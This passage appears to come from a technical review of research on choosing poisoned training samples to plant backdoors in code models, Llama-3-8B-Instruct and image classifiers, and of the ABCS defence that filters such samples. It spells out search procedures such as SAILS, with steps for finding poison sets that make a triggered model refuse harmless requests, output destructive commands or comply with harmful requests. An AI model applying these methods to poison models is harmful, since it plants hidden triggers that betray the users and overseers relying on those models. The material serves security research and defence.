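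| Rewritten constant | 0.17% | 38.9 (42.8) | 8.5 (0.9) | 8.2 (1.4) | 86.9 (0.4) |

Both published scores fail with at least one trigger. RD does no better than an unpoisoned model at any of the three ratios with generated statements or rewritten constants. PFS is nearly perfect with the three inserted statements but does no better than an unpoisoned model with rewritten constants. Of the scores tested, only TNCS works with all five triggers, though an attacker who planned to insert a statement would do slightly better with PFS at most ratios.

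According to Lee and colleagues, RD fails because it selects the pairs that the model is most certain are clones, and the content of those pairs conflicts with the new label. They say PFS fails because the trigger changes only one number, which barely affects the features, so all pairs get nearly the same similarity and the ranking can't distinguish them.

However, an uninformative ranking should do about as well as chance. At a ratio of 0.20% with rewritten constants, random selection reached 79.3% and PFS only 9.0%, so the similarity ranking must favour pairs that contribute unusually little. It may rank long programs highest, and a single changed number in a long program may have little effect on what the network learns. If so, the small differences in similarity are not noise, and a ranking that is perfectly stable across pools reliably leads the search to a bad set.

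The spreads are so large that many averages don't match the result of any run. For RD with the assertion, one run at about 98% and two at about 7% would give the mean of 37.2 and standard deviation of 52.7. In most runs near the threshold, the model probably learns the backdoor either almost completely or not at all, so a better score mainly raises the chance that a run succeeds.

On defect detection, the TNCS search took about as long as two of the full training runs in FUS, so a comparison at equal compute would be against the better of two random sets. Lee and colleagues instead compare TNCS with the average random set, and they do not retrain on the same set with new seeds.

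### Results on code repair

Random selection is the only comparison method for code repair because Lee and colleagues found no existing score that could handle a generated sequence. An unpoisoned model almost never produces the attacker's exact patch, so the baseline success rate is close to zero.

TNCS has higher mean success in all fifteen settings. Its lead averages about 3 points at ratios of 0.30% and 0.25%. At 0.20%, the lead averages 20 points and ranges from 4.7 with the assertion to 36.9 with renamed functions. The spread also shrinks, from 27.3 to 4.5 points with rewritten constants, but only from 31.8 to 28.5 with the assertion.

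Another experiment in the paper suggests that the largest gains are partly luck. Lee and colleagues repeated random selection using only a random half or quarter of the training data, which should work about as well as selecting from all of it. But with the false condition, mean success was 57.8% for the full data, 74.7% for half and 81.9% for a quarter. TNCS reached 84.8%, which is 27 points above random selection from the full data but only 3 points above random selection from a quarter. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on any single result at the smallest budgets.

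### When the scoring model differs from the victim

To test transfer between architectures, Lee and colleagues swapped CodeBERT for CodeT5, another pretrained code model, on defect detection at a poisoning ratio of 0.3%. Selecting the poisoned samples with a different model from the one attacked lowered attack success by at most 3.0 points, and the selected sets still beat random ones in every case.

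The loss is larger as a share of the gain over random selection. Against CodeBERT with rewritten constants, random selection reached 60.4%, TNCS with the matching model 67.8% and TNCS with CodeT5 64.8%. The mismatch therefore removed 40% of the gain, and nearly 60% with the false condition. Selection with RD or FUS on images generally kept more of its gain when only the architecture changed.

Changing the scoring model's learning rate and batch size lowered TNCS by up to 3.3 points on defect detection. With rewritten constants, success unexpectedly rose from 67.8% to 78.0% when the scoring model had only a quarter of the victim's data. Lee and colleagues do not identify the cause. One epoch on a quarter of the data takes a quarter as many training steps, so the attacker may have computed the scores at a better point in training. With the full data, they tried no training shorter than one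 epoch, and success generally fell with more epochs.

They did not test models substantially larger than CodeBERT and CodeT5, and they did not test defences.

### Rounds, filtration and the missing test of rank stability

The ablations all use defect detection, mostly with rewritten constants. Success with TNCS rose from 63.8% after three rounds to 67.8% after ten and 72.1% after fifteen. RD did worse than random selection when there were few rounds, and clearly better only from thirteen rounds on. The best starting filtration ratio was 0.3, or 0.15 for code repair, and both larger and smaller values did worse. Lee and colleagues adopted the settings that worked best for TNCS, so the other scores may have been at a disadvantage.

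If the ranking were perfectly stable, then after three rounds the survivors of the last cut would be the top 48% of all programs scored so far. After ten rounds they would be the top 28%, and after fifteen the top 25%. The last five rounds would therefore hardly improve the selection, yet success rose as much in them as in the previous seven. This could be chance, or single scores may be noisy and rescoring survivors over several rounds helps, which would fit RD's late improvement.

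One ablation shows how weak the evidence for a ranking can be. Lee and colleagues tried a version of TNCS that uses only the target's log-probability on the triggered program. With two classes, RD equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_t)$, so this version must rank programs in either the same order as RD or the reverse, depending on whether it keeps the absolute value. It reached 62.8% with rewritten constants and 92.2% with the false condition, compared with 60.7% and 93.3% for RD. Either the rankings were identical and the results differed by 1 to 2 points because of chance or the schedule, or the rankings were opposite and worked about equally well.

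Reversing the TNCS ranking had a clearer effect. With rewritten constants at 0.5%, keeping the lowest scorers gave 60.6%, compared with 84.5% for random selection and 87.2% for the highest scorers, so avoiding low scorers mattered much more than finding high ones. Choosing the highest scorers also helped at the smallest budget. With the false condition at 0.1%, they gained 10 points over random selection, while the lowest scorers lost 6.

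These experiments show that TNCS scores carry some information about contribution, but they don't show whether two programs keep their order when the pool changes. Lee and colleagues don't report the correlation between rounds or how often programs swap places. The survivors' scores from successive rounds could be used for a first estimate, although they mix the effects of the pool and the seed.

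## Scoring whole sets in language-model fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues looked for a better score for single samples, but Muhamed and colleagues argue that poisoned samples interact too strongly for individual scores to find the best sets. In their experiments, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which set was chosen. Their method, SAILS (Set-level Audit-Informed Iterative Learned Selection), therefore predicts the effect of whole sets.

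In their main experiments, they fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct to plant three backdoors. When the trigger appears, the model refuses harmless requests ("refusal"), answers with a destructive system command ("command") or agrees to harmful requests ("compliance"). In the small version of each benchmark, the poison set contains 4 samples chosen from 900 candidates for refusal, 5 from 900 for command and 2 from 800 for compliance. The clean data consist of only 100 or 200 examples.

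### Imprecise scores and missing interactions

The individual scores in this comparison are mostly influence scores, which estimate from gradients how much training on a sample would help the backdoor. Many have the form

$$s_i = \bar{g}^\top M g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of poisoned sample $i$ and $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient over a set of triggered prompts with the target response. If $M$ is the identity matrix, a sample scores highly when its gradient is long and points the same way as $\bar{g}$. The classic influence function uses the inverse of the Hessian for $M$, to account for the curvature of the training loss. TRAK first compresses the gradients with a random projection and estimates the curvature from clean examples.

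The attacker computes these scores once, from a fixed reference model, so the ranking is as stable across sets as the PFS ranking, but it can still be wrong. Muhamed and colleagues split the error into two parts. Precision loss is the difference between a sample's score and the individual effect the score is meant to estimate. Additivity loss comes from summing the scores as if the interactions in the pair model above were zero. A better influence estimate reduces precision loss but does not change additivity loss.

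Influence estimates lose precision even in linear regression. Hu and colleagues show that the influence function understates the effect of removing a sample by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the sample's leverage. If two samples have influence estimates of 1.0 and 0.8 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.5, their true effects are 1.1 and 1.6, so the estimates rank them in the wrong order.

In language models the errors are much larger. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model with each candidate as the only poisoned sample and measured the triggered loss, which is the average loss on the target response to triggered prompts. They then ranked the candidates by this loss and compared the ranking with the one given by TRAK scores. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance. TRAK's top 100 contained 25 of the 100 best single samples for refusal, 19 for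 command and 3 for compliance. A random selection of 100 would be expected to contain 11 to 13.

The influence function extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change in each sample's weight, so a group's estimated effect on test loss is the sum of its members' estimated effects, as Koh and colleagues point out. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds the second-order term, which contains a contribution from every pair of samples.

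Interactions do not always rule out ranking, however. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, look for the $K$ samples whose removal changes a regression coefficient the most. With one coefficient of interest, after adjusting for the other variables, removing a set $S$ changes it by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{T - \sum_{i \in S} c_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ measures how strongly sample $i$ pulls on the coefficient, and $c_i$ is the sample's contribution to $T$, the total that holds the coefficient in place. Suppose that $T = 10$, A and B have $w = 3$ and $2.9$ with $c = 0.1$ each, and C and D both have $w = 1.4$ and $c = 4.5$. Removing A alone changes the coefficient by 0.30, removing B alone changes it by 0.29, and removing either C or D alone changes it by 0.25. But removing A and B together changes it by 0.60, while removing C and D together changes it by 2.8. A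 greedy search would start with A, so it could never reach the best pair, C and D.

To solve the problem, Konrad and Kuschnig rank the samples by $w_i + \eta c_i$, take the top $K$, set $\eta$ to the influence of that set, and repeat until the set stops changing. In the example, the first ranking, with $\eta = 0$, selects A and B. The next, with $\eta = 0.60$, selects C and D, and the round after that selects them again. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this procedure always finds the best set, but their proof depends on the ratio formula, and nobody has a comparable formula for fine-tuning a language model.

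### How SAILS searches for a set

Without a formula, Muhamed and colleagues learn from experiments how sets behave. With their default settings, SAILS works as follows.

1. The attacker draws 500 random sets of $K$ candidates. For each set, the attacker fine-tunes the model on the clean data plus the set and measures the triggered loss.
2. The attacker trains a scoring model to predict this loss from the combined texts of a set. The default is DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters.
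3. The attacker draws 500,000 new random sets and predicts the loss for each one.
4. The attacker fine-tunes the model on ten of these sets, eight with the best predictions and two picked at random.
5. The attacker adds the ten results to the scoring model's training data, retrains it and returns to step 3.
6. When the budget of fine-tuning runs is used up, the attacker keeps the set with the lowest measured loss.

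SAILS uses the scoring model only to decide which sets to test, and makes the final choice from measured results. The filter-and-refill loop for images, as printed, never measures attack success. SAILS also never discards individual samples, so a sample from a failed set can appear again with different samples.

The scoring model predicts loss because attack success carries too little information. On refusal, 82% of random sets never produced the target response, so if the model were trained on success rates, most of the training values would be zero. When the researchers tried training on success rates, the resulting scorer relied heavily on one sample.

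Retraining the scoring model matters because the search selects sets that are rare among the random ones used to train it at first. Ten sets out of 500,000 are the top 0.002%, and the chance that 500 random sets include at least one of them is about 1%. The first scoring model therefore has to extrapolate in the region where the attacker uses it. Choosing new sets with the current scorer raised attack success by about 3 to 8 percentage points over using the same number of runs on random sets. Without the random picks in step 4, results got worse after about 12 rounds.

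The share of possible sets that step 3 covers depends on set size. Its 500,000 draws include most of the 319,600 pairs of compliance samples. There are about 27 billion sets of four refusal samples, and one round covers roughly one in 54,000 of them.

### What the shortlist can miss

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attacker can lose by testing only a shortlist. Let $A(S)$ be the actual attack success of a set, as before, and $\hat{A}(S)$ the predicted success. $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best of all the sets proposed in a round, $Q$ is the shortlist of sets with the highest predictions, and $S_{\text{out}}$ is the best set in $Q$. The shortlist regret is the difference in success between $S_{\text{best}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$. Writing $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the theorem is

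$$A(S_{\text{best}}) - A(S_{\text{out}}) \leq \left[A(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat{A}(S_{\text{best}})\right]_+ + \min_{S \in Q}\left[\hat{A}(S) - A(S)\right]_+.$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the scorer underestimates the best proposed set, plus the smallest amount by which it overestimates any set on the shortlist.

Suppose the attacker proposes three sets and tests two.

| Set | Predicted success | Actual success | On the shortlist |
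|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | yes |
| 2 | 70% | 65% | yes |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | no |

The attacker chooses set 2 and loses 10 points compared with set 3. The scorer underestimates set 3 by 15 points and overestimates the two shortlisted sets by 40 and 5 points, so the bound is 15 + 5 = 20 points. The large error on set 1 does no harm because the attacker also tests set 2. If the attacker tested only set 1, the loss would be 35 points and the bound would be 55.

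The proof is that if the best set is missing from the shortlist, every listed set has a predicted score at least as high as the best set's. A listed set can then be worse than the best one only to the extent that the scorer predicted too low a score for the best set or too high a score for the listed one.

The theorem shows why a rough scorer can be good enough, since the scorer only has to place one strong set somewhere on the list. The theorem assumes exact measurements and compares the result with the best proposed set, which may be far from the best possible one. It also puts no limit on the prediction errors, and the bound becomes useless if the scorer badly underrates even one strong set.

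### Results with equal numbers of training runs

The table shows attack success on held-out prompts. For methods that test several sets, it shows the result for the set with the lowest measured loss on separate validation prompts. The TRAK variant has the highest average among the influence scores in the main comparison. It reorders TRAK's top candidates by how similar their internal representations in the model are to those of triggered prompts.

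| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| TRAK variant | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| TRAK variant | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| Greedy construction | 1,600 to 4,500 | 76% | 97% | 61% | 78% |
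| SAILS | 3,000 | 78% | 91% | 74% | 81% |

Muhamed and colleagues emphasise a gain of 30 points over the best influence score on each benchmark, but that comparison used 1,500 runs for SAILS and 10 for the influence scores. With 1,500 runs for each method, SAILS's gain over the TRAK variant is 21 points.

Testing the 1,500 sets with the highest summed influence scores gave the same mean result as testing 1,500 random sets. The high-scoring sets did better for refusal and worse for the other two backdoors. They probably have too many members in common. Sixteen samples can form more than 1,500 different sets of four, so the top-ranked sets may cover very few samples.

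The advantage of SAILS is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, which reports the strongest configuration for each benchmark. The paper compares two ways of searching with the learned scorer, and using either one on every benchmark would have given an average of 72% or 73%, still about 16 points ahead of the alternatives.

The results show that selecting samples by influence score works poorly in this setting. None of these baselines is a filter-and-refill loop, in which a sample's score can depend on the other samples in the pool, so whether the loop would do better is untested.

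### Measured interactions

Greedy construction gives the most direct evidence about interactions. It works like the adaptive greedy method, but fine-tunes the model to test every possible addition. For refusal, the greedy set had a success rate of 0% with two samples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four samples that worked best individually reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best sample reached 0%.

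The rise from 0% to 76% does not by itself show that rankings change. The model gives the target response only once that response becomes more likely than an ordinary answer, so success can jump after a threshold even if every added sample lowers the loss by the same amount. The same applies to the larger benchmarks, where sets of up to four samples never succeeded and slightly larger ones did. Muhamed and colleagues call this direct evidence of interactions, but an interaction that all samples share leaves their order unchanged.

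Comparing sets of the same size avoids this problem. The greedy set scored 27 points higher than the four best singles, so an attacker can lose that much by ranking samples individually, even with exact measurements. The ten sets that plain TRAK ranked highest included one that reached 37%. Replacing TRAK's estimates with exact single effects would thus have gained about 12 points, and accounting for the other samples another 27. This division is rough because it rests on one benchmark and a single set of best singles, but it suggests that additivity loss was the larger problem for refusal.

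The four copies are an extreme case of redundancy. Less obvious redundancy also seems to matter, since the best refusal sets cover very different subjects. The quality of individual samples still counts, because one instruction appears in 16 of the 22 most successful sets. Which samples stand out depends on the target behaviour. None of the ten most over-represented samples in the best refusal sets was among the best samples for the command backdoor, although both backdoors use the same candidates and trigger.

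On compliance, greedy construction reached 61% and SAILS with 3,000 runs reached 74%. The greedy method tests every pair that contains the best single sample, so the better pair SAILS found probably does not contain it. This is not conclusive because both methods selected pairs by validation loss, while the table shows success on other prompts.

### A linear scorer does almost as well

Muhamed and colleagues in effect tested whether interactions between samples matter most by trying a scorer that ignores them. It is a linear regression on the average of the samples' embeddings, the vectors in which the victim model represents their texts. Because the regression is linear, it gives each sample a fixed score and averages the scores. They compared this scorer with DistilBERT and with a graph network designed to represent pairs of samples. They trained each scorer on about 500 random sets and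 then used it to rank 300 others. The table shows the mean triggered loss of each scorer's ten top-ranked sets, where lower is better.

| Scorer | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average embedding | 0.322 | 0.224 | 0.426 |
| DistilBERT, text of the whole set | 0.329 | 0.258 | 0.402 |
| Graph network | 0.314 | 0.234 | 0.402 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.296 | 0.199 | 0.370 |
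| Random ranking | 0.861 | 0.364 | 0.602 |

The linear scorer did best on command and beat DistilBERT on refusal. It fell behind only on compliance, where adding the similarity between the two samples as an input helped most.

Much of the advantage over influence scores therefore comes from learning from measured sets, and less comes from modelling interactions. A linear score fitted to sets of four reflects how well a sample works on average with three others, as the Banzhaf value does for subsets of all sizes. TRAK instead estimates a sample's effect from the gradients of one reference model. Scorers also did worse when they learned from smaller sets than those they had to rank, particularly the graph network when it learned only from single samples.

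Ranking 300 random sets is easier than finding an exceptional one, and interactions between samples may matter more among the best sets. But the linear scorer also did well in full searches, where its choices for the refusal and command backdoors were the strongest in one comparison. For these two backdoors, an attacker could have ranked samples one by one and still found strong sets, if the scores came from tests of whole sets.

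### More candidates and harder searches

An enlarged candidate set still contains all the original candidates, so a good selection method should do at least as well with it. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, with two poisoned samples and 20 clean ones. When they enlarged the candidate set from 900 to 50,000, the highest TRAK scores rose, but attack success for the best of the ten top-ranked sets fell from 36% to 16%. SAILS improved from 60% to 68%. Random sets did equally well at both sizes, so the added candidates were not worse on average.

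This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it hard enough. Among 50,000 candidates, more samples have scores that greatly exceed their real effect, and these rank highest. Rewriting a poisoned sample to raise its TRAK score had similarly mixed results. The score roughly doubled for all three backdoors, and success rose from 38% to 69% for refusal but stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two.

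Sets chosen by TRAK do poorly partly because their samples are redundant, which the attacker can reduce without training a scorer. On the larger refusal benchmark, with nine poisoned samples, sets chosen purely by TRAK reached 3% to 6%, well below the average of 20% for random sets. Subtracting a penalty for similarity to samples already in the set raised this to 76%, close to the 80% that SAILS reached. On the command benchmark, TRAK with the penalty reached only 49%, compared with 69% for SAILS. The 76% and 49% are the best results from a range of penalties and candidate-set sizes. Choosing by diversity alone did worse than TRAK without a penalty.

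A learned scorer can mislead the search in the same way. When the scorer had been trained on few labelled sets, scoring more candidates sometimes led to weaker sets. The researchers also compared two search methods. The best-of-$N$ search in SAILS scores many random sets and tests the top few, while one-at-a-time replacement keeps swapping a member of a set for another candidate as long as the prediction improves.

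| Search | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of $N$ | 67% | 88% | 62% |
| One-at-a-time replacement | 72% | 92% | 54% |

Replacement finds sets with much better predicted results than random draws, which helps if the predictions are accurate. If they are wrong, it increasingly picks sets that the scorer overrates, and in some runs attack success fell below 10% while the predicted results kept improving. Best-of-$N$ is safer because it only chooses among randomly drawn sets.

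With a purely additive scorer, one-at-a-time replacement ends with the $K$ highest-scoring samples. This search with the linear scorer reached a triggered loss of 0.056 on command, compared with 0.095 for best-of-$N$. If the linear scorer used only the average embedding, it was additive, and the search that beat best-of-$N$ was equivalent to plain top-$K$ selection.

### An earlier joint method for images

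Three years earlier, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, had also tried to choose the whole set together. Their method, LPS, gives each training image $x_i$ a mask value $m_i$ of 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 otherwise, and solves

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{m} \sum_i \left[(1 - m_i)\, L\left(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\right) + m_i\, L\left(f_\theta(\tau(x_i)), t\right)\right].$$

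The mask selects the images that make training hardest, and the scoring model learns from them. Zhu and colleagues expect a backdoor that a network learns from hard samples to work on easier ones too. They exclude the target class and take the same share of images from every other class.

The two steps alternate. The attacker trains the scoring model for one epoch, updates the mask for the entire data set, and repeats this 15 times without restarting the model. With the parameters fixed, the sum has a separate term for each image, so the best mask simply takes the images in each class with the highest value of

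$$L\left(f_\theta(\tau(x)), t\right) - L\left(f_\theta(x), y\right).$$

The method therefore reduces the joint problem to ranking single samples again. Interactions between samples affect the ranking only through the scoring model, which was trained on the previous selection. The attacker can score every image without adding it to the poison set, so the method avoids the dilemma over pool size. It needs 15 epochs of training, compared with 600 for FUS in these experiments.

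Zhu and colleagues selected CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 and attacked a ResNet-34. With 108 poisoned images and a patch trigger, the attack success rate was 62.6% for random selection, 64.7% for FUS and 76.4% for LPS. In a clean-label attack of the same size, the rates were 12.0%, 16.1% and 32.7%. With 27 images and the patch, all three stayed below 1%. They suggest that so few samples contain too little information to plant the backdoor, whichever images the attacker picks.

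Much of LPS's lead over FUS comes from its rules about classes, which bar it from picking target-class images and require it to balance the classes. In a separate test with the patch trigger, dropping both rules cut the lead from 12.6 points to 3.5. With three other triggers, doing so cut the lead by between a third and just over half.

LPS also selects different images from FUS. The formula subtracts the loss on the clean image, so an image scores highly if the network confidently predicts its true class and still gives the target class a low probability. These images turn out to have few forgetting events, whereas FUS selects images with many. Yang and colleagues likewise found that typical images worked best in small sets.

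### Where the SAILS results carry over

Each labelled set in SAILS requires a full fine-tuning run. One small benchmark with 1,500 runs took about 76 hours on a single high-end processor, and the larger benchmarks need about 40 minutes per run instead of three. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained the scorer on the small benchmarks and used it to choose sets for the large ones, testing only about ten at full scale. Success was 80% for refusal, 69% for command and 58% for compliance. Using the same total computation to test random sets at full scale gave 58%, 49% and 48%. The scorer was useful even though it was trained on sets of two to five samples and used to rank sets of five to nine.

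With fewer than about 100 runs, there is too little data to train a scorer. On SmolLM, TRAK reached 36% with ten runs, and SAILS reached 68% with about 370. Reinforcement learning, which trained a language model to write poison sets and rewarded it based on the measured results, reached 74% after about 6,500 runs. According to the main text, SAILS needed an eighteenth as many runs as reinforcement learning, but an appendix lists about 1,068 runs for the same 68%, which would be a sixth as many.

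The method also worked on other tasks, though its gain over random sets varied. For a shopping agent with two poisoned examples, SAILS reached 91%, compared with 84% for the best of 750 random pairs. For a model that writes system commands, with 12 poisoned examples, SAILS reached 67% and the best random set reached 47%. SAILS also works through a fine-tuning service that gives no access to the model's internals, where it reached 72% with 200 runs, compared with 46% for the best random set.

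The selected sets transfer much less reliably than the scorer. The researchers tested ten sets chosen for Llama-3-8B and ten random sets on nine other models. The best selected set had a lower triggered loss than the best random set in 16 of 27 comparisons. Coin flips would do at least that well about a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence of any general advantage. In the worst case, a command backdoor in Mistral-7B, the best random set had a loss of 0.006 and the best selected set had a loss of 0.438.

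All of these poison sets are tiny. For the main benchmarks, the researchers deliberately used the smallest sizes at which the attack worked, where the choice of samples matters most. In a random draw of several hundred samples, good and bad ones average out more. The default scorer also accepts at most 512 tokens, too few for the texts of such a large set. The experiments don't cover active defences or poisoning during pretraining.

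The main benchmarks train on all the data at every step instead of in small random batches, so the same poison set always gives the same result. This removes most of the noise that makes contributions hard to measure. When the researchers retrained on the selected sets with ordinary mini-batches and five seeds, SAILS still had a higher mean success rate than the best influence score on all three backdoors, but the results varied a lot between seeds. An attacker labeling sets under those conditions would need more runs or would train the scorer on noisier data.

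Whether a set appears to work at all can depend on the training procedure. With twice as much clean data, the selected sets had a 0% success rate under full-batch training, but some mini-batch runs on the same data reached up to 71%.

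## Ranking and discarding samples in defence

When training data comes from unknown sources, a few thousand of the 50,000 images may carry a trigger, and the defender wants to train on a subset without them. Like the attacker's search, many defences train a model, score every sample, discard one end of the ranking and train again. The defender's task is easier in one respect, because the defender only has to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, while the attacker has to rank the poisoned samples against each other.

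In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) treat this as coreset selection, the search for a small subset on which a model trains about as well as on all the data. Their method, ABCS, assumes that the defender controls training but has no samples known to be clean.

### What cumulative entropy measures

The researchers first tried several existing scores, including forgetting counts and the formula behind the RD score. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with Blend, the standard blended-picture attack, and kept the samples with the highest scores. Only one loss-based score, the RD formula summed over many epochs, kept attack success low, at 2% to 6%. But it failed against WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

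ABCS instead uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the network is about a sample. If the network gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all classes are equally likely. A network usually learns the trigger quickly, so the entropy of poisoned samples drops within a few epochs, while the entropy of difficult clean images stays high for much longer.

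The entropy at a single epoch is an unreliable guide. It varies between runs, and late in training the network is confident about nearly everything, so the gap between clean and poisoned samples almost closes. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore rescale the entropies at each epoch $t$ to run from 0 to 1 and average them over $T$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t(x) - \min_j H_t(x_j)}{\max_j H_t(x_j) - \min_j H_t(x_j)}.$$

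Suppose a poisoned image has rescaled entropies of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 over four epochs, and a clean one has 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They differ by only 0.1 in the last epoch, but their averages, 0.2 and 0.45, differ by 0.25.

Unlike the RD formula, entropy does not depend on the label. Suppose the network gives a triggered truck labelled "airplane" a truck probability of 0.99 and an airplane probability of 0.01. Its RD score is 1.40, close to the maximum, so a defender who keeps high-scoring samples would keep it. Its entropy is only 0.06, so ABCS would probably discard it. This may be one reason more poisoned samples got through with the RD formula.

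ABCS also discards many clean images that are easy for the network. This reduces accuracy only slightly if the remaining images contain the same information, and Toneva and colleagues had already shown that CIFAR-10 contains many redundant images. Because the defender doesn't need to keep every clean image, the cut can be strict enough to remove almost all the poisoned ones.

### From the subset to a clean model

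With the settings used for images, the defence works as follows.

1. The defender trains a network on all the data for ten epochs. The average entropy of the correctly classified samples becomes the threshold that determines the size of the subset.
2. For another 40 epochs, the defender trains on all the data, partly unlearns the samples with above-average entropy, and then adds every sample's new entropy to its running score.
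3. The defender keeps the samples with the highest scores and trains a new network on them from scratch for 200 epochs.

To unlearn a sample, the defender trains the network towards a less confident answer. With ten classes, the target probability is 0.19 for the sample's label and 0.09 for each of the others. This keeps the network uncertain about difficult clean images, which widens their distance from the poisoned ones. It helped most against WaNet, whose trigger the network learns more slowly.

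On CIFAR-10, the subset contained 54% to 58% of the images. For five of eight attacks, at most 0.01% of the subset was poisoned, compared with 5% of the full data in most of the attacks. The highest share was 0.54%, for Adaptive Blend, a variant designed to resist defences. About 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images remained in that subset.

### Comparison with other defences

Zhao and Wressnegger compared ABCS with five defences that also need no clean reference data. ABL unlearns the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. DBD first learns image features without using the labels. CBD trains a backdoored network, then a second one that is as independent of it as possible. V&B uses a backdoored network to flag suspicious samples. The fifth, HARVEY, is Zhao and Wressnegger's own earlier method, from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025).

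The table shows results for a ResNet18 over eight attacks, with five runs each. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time, and mean clean accuracy was 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Highest attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Highest attack success |
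|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 88.6% | 25.6% | 62.4% | 89.5% | 57.6% | 99.9% |
| DBD | 92.5% | 28.7% | 99.8% | 92.7% | 38.5% | 99.7% |
| CBD | 90.4% | 43.9% | 83.1% | 84.2% | 67.2% | 97.4% |
| V&B | 93.9% | 21.5% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 65.2% | 98.6% |
| HARVEY | 93.7% | 15.3% | 75.4% | 97.3% | 25.6% | 99.8% |
| ABCS | 94.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 97.8% | 1.4% | 7.9% |

Each of the other defences failed against at least one attack on both data sets. ABCS did worst against Adaptive Blend, where attack success still stayed below 8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, ABCS reduced attack success to about 0.5% or less for six of the seven attacks.

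The defence also has little effect on accuracy when the training data is unpoisoned. Clean accuracy was 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, and 61.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 62.2%. The whole procedure took 0.75 to 1.25 times as long as ordinary training, because the final network trains on fewer images.

Discarding samples lowers clean accuracy more when the data contain little redundancy. The researchers reduced CIFAR-10 to its more informative half, poisoned it, and then ran ABCS. The method automatically kept about 76% of the images instead of 55%, and attack success stayed between 1.1% and 4.4%. But clean accuracy was 1.2 to 1.9 points lower than without the defence.

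### A search that shrinks and never refills

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ABCS against an adversary who uses its score to choose the poison set. In the simplest version, the adversary ranks the clean images by cumulative entropy and poisons the top 5%. Across seven attacks, the success rates after ABCS were 1.3% to 11.7%, compared with 0.8% to 5.7% in the main experiments. Poisoning these images also weakened some backdoors; WaNet succeeded only 79% of the time without a defence. This fits the finding by Wu, Sun and colleagues that choosing hard images can make an attack less effective when the attacker changes the label.

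The second version repeats the ranking. The adversary first poisons the half of the data with the highest scores. In each round, it trains a new network for 40 epochs, scores all the poisoned images, and restores the lowest-scoring ones to their clean form. The search stops at the target poisoning ratio. With a 5% target on CIFAR-10, the poisoned set shrinks from 25,000 images to 2,500, so a five-round search restores 4,500 per round.

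With a pool of 2,500, $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten rounds, the filter-and-refill loop scores at most 13,750 candidates, and half of the set it returns is unscored. The shrinking search scores 25,000 poisoned images in its first round, and every image it returns has survived every cut. But the shrinking search can't recover a useful sample once it discards it, while the loop may draw that sample again.

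Retraining after each cut only helps if ranks change as the pool shrinks. Otherwise, the adversary could score the 25,000 images once and keep the top 2,500. A change in ranks is plausible, since Xia and colleagues found that large pools hide differences between poisoned samples, and the first pool here is ten times the size of theirs. Entropy produces fewer ties than forgetting counts, but if the network learns all the poisoned samples almost at once, the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

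The schedule partly limits the damage because it removes the smallest share of the pool when the scores are probably least reliable. Each round removes the same number of images, so in a five-round search the first cut takes 18% of the pool and the last takes 64%. Still, the last ranking comes from a pool of 7,000 images, almost three times the size of the final set. With ten rounds, that pool is 4,750 images.

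The researchers ran this search for Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the resulting backdoors succeeded at least 91% of the time. The table shows attack success after ABCS, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Choice of poisoned images | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.8% (0.1) | 0.9% (0.2) |
| Single ranking on clean data | 1.8% (0.9) | 6.4% (2.8) |
| Shrinking search, 5 rounds | 0.9% (0.1) | 3.2% (2.7) |
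| Shrinking search, 10 rounds | 1.5% (0.5) | 2.4% (1.3) |

ABCS remained effective after the shrinking search, and clean accuracy stayed above 94%. Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that poisoned samples were still not nearly as uncertain as informative clean ones after the search.

However, the search also did no better than the single ranking, which needs only one training run. There may be no poison set that the defence handles badly, or the search may have failed to find one because its early rankings were distorted. The test can't distinguish these explanations, so it shows only that ABCS resists this search. The test also covers just two attacks, and the adversary ranks images only by the defence's score, without measuring how much they contribute to the backdoor.

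### Learning the backdoor to find its samples

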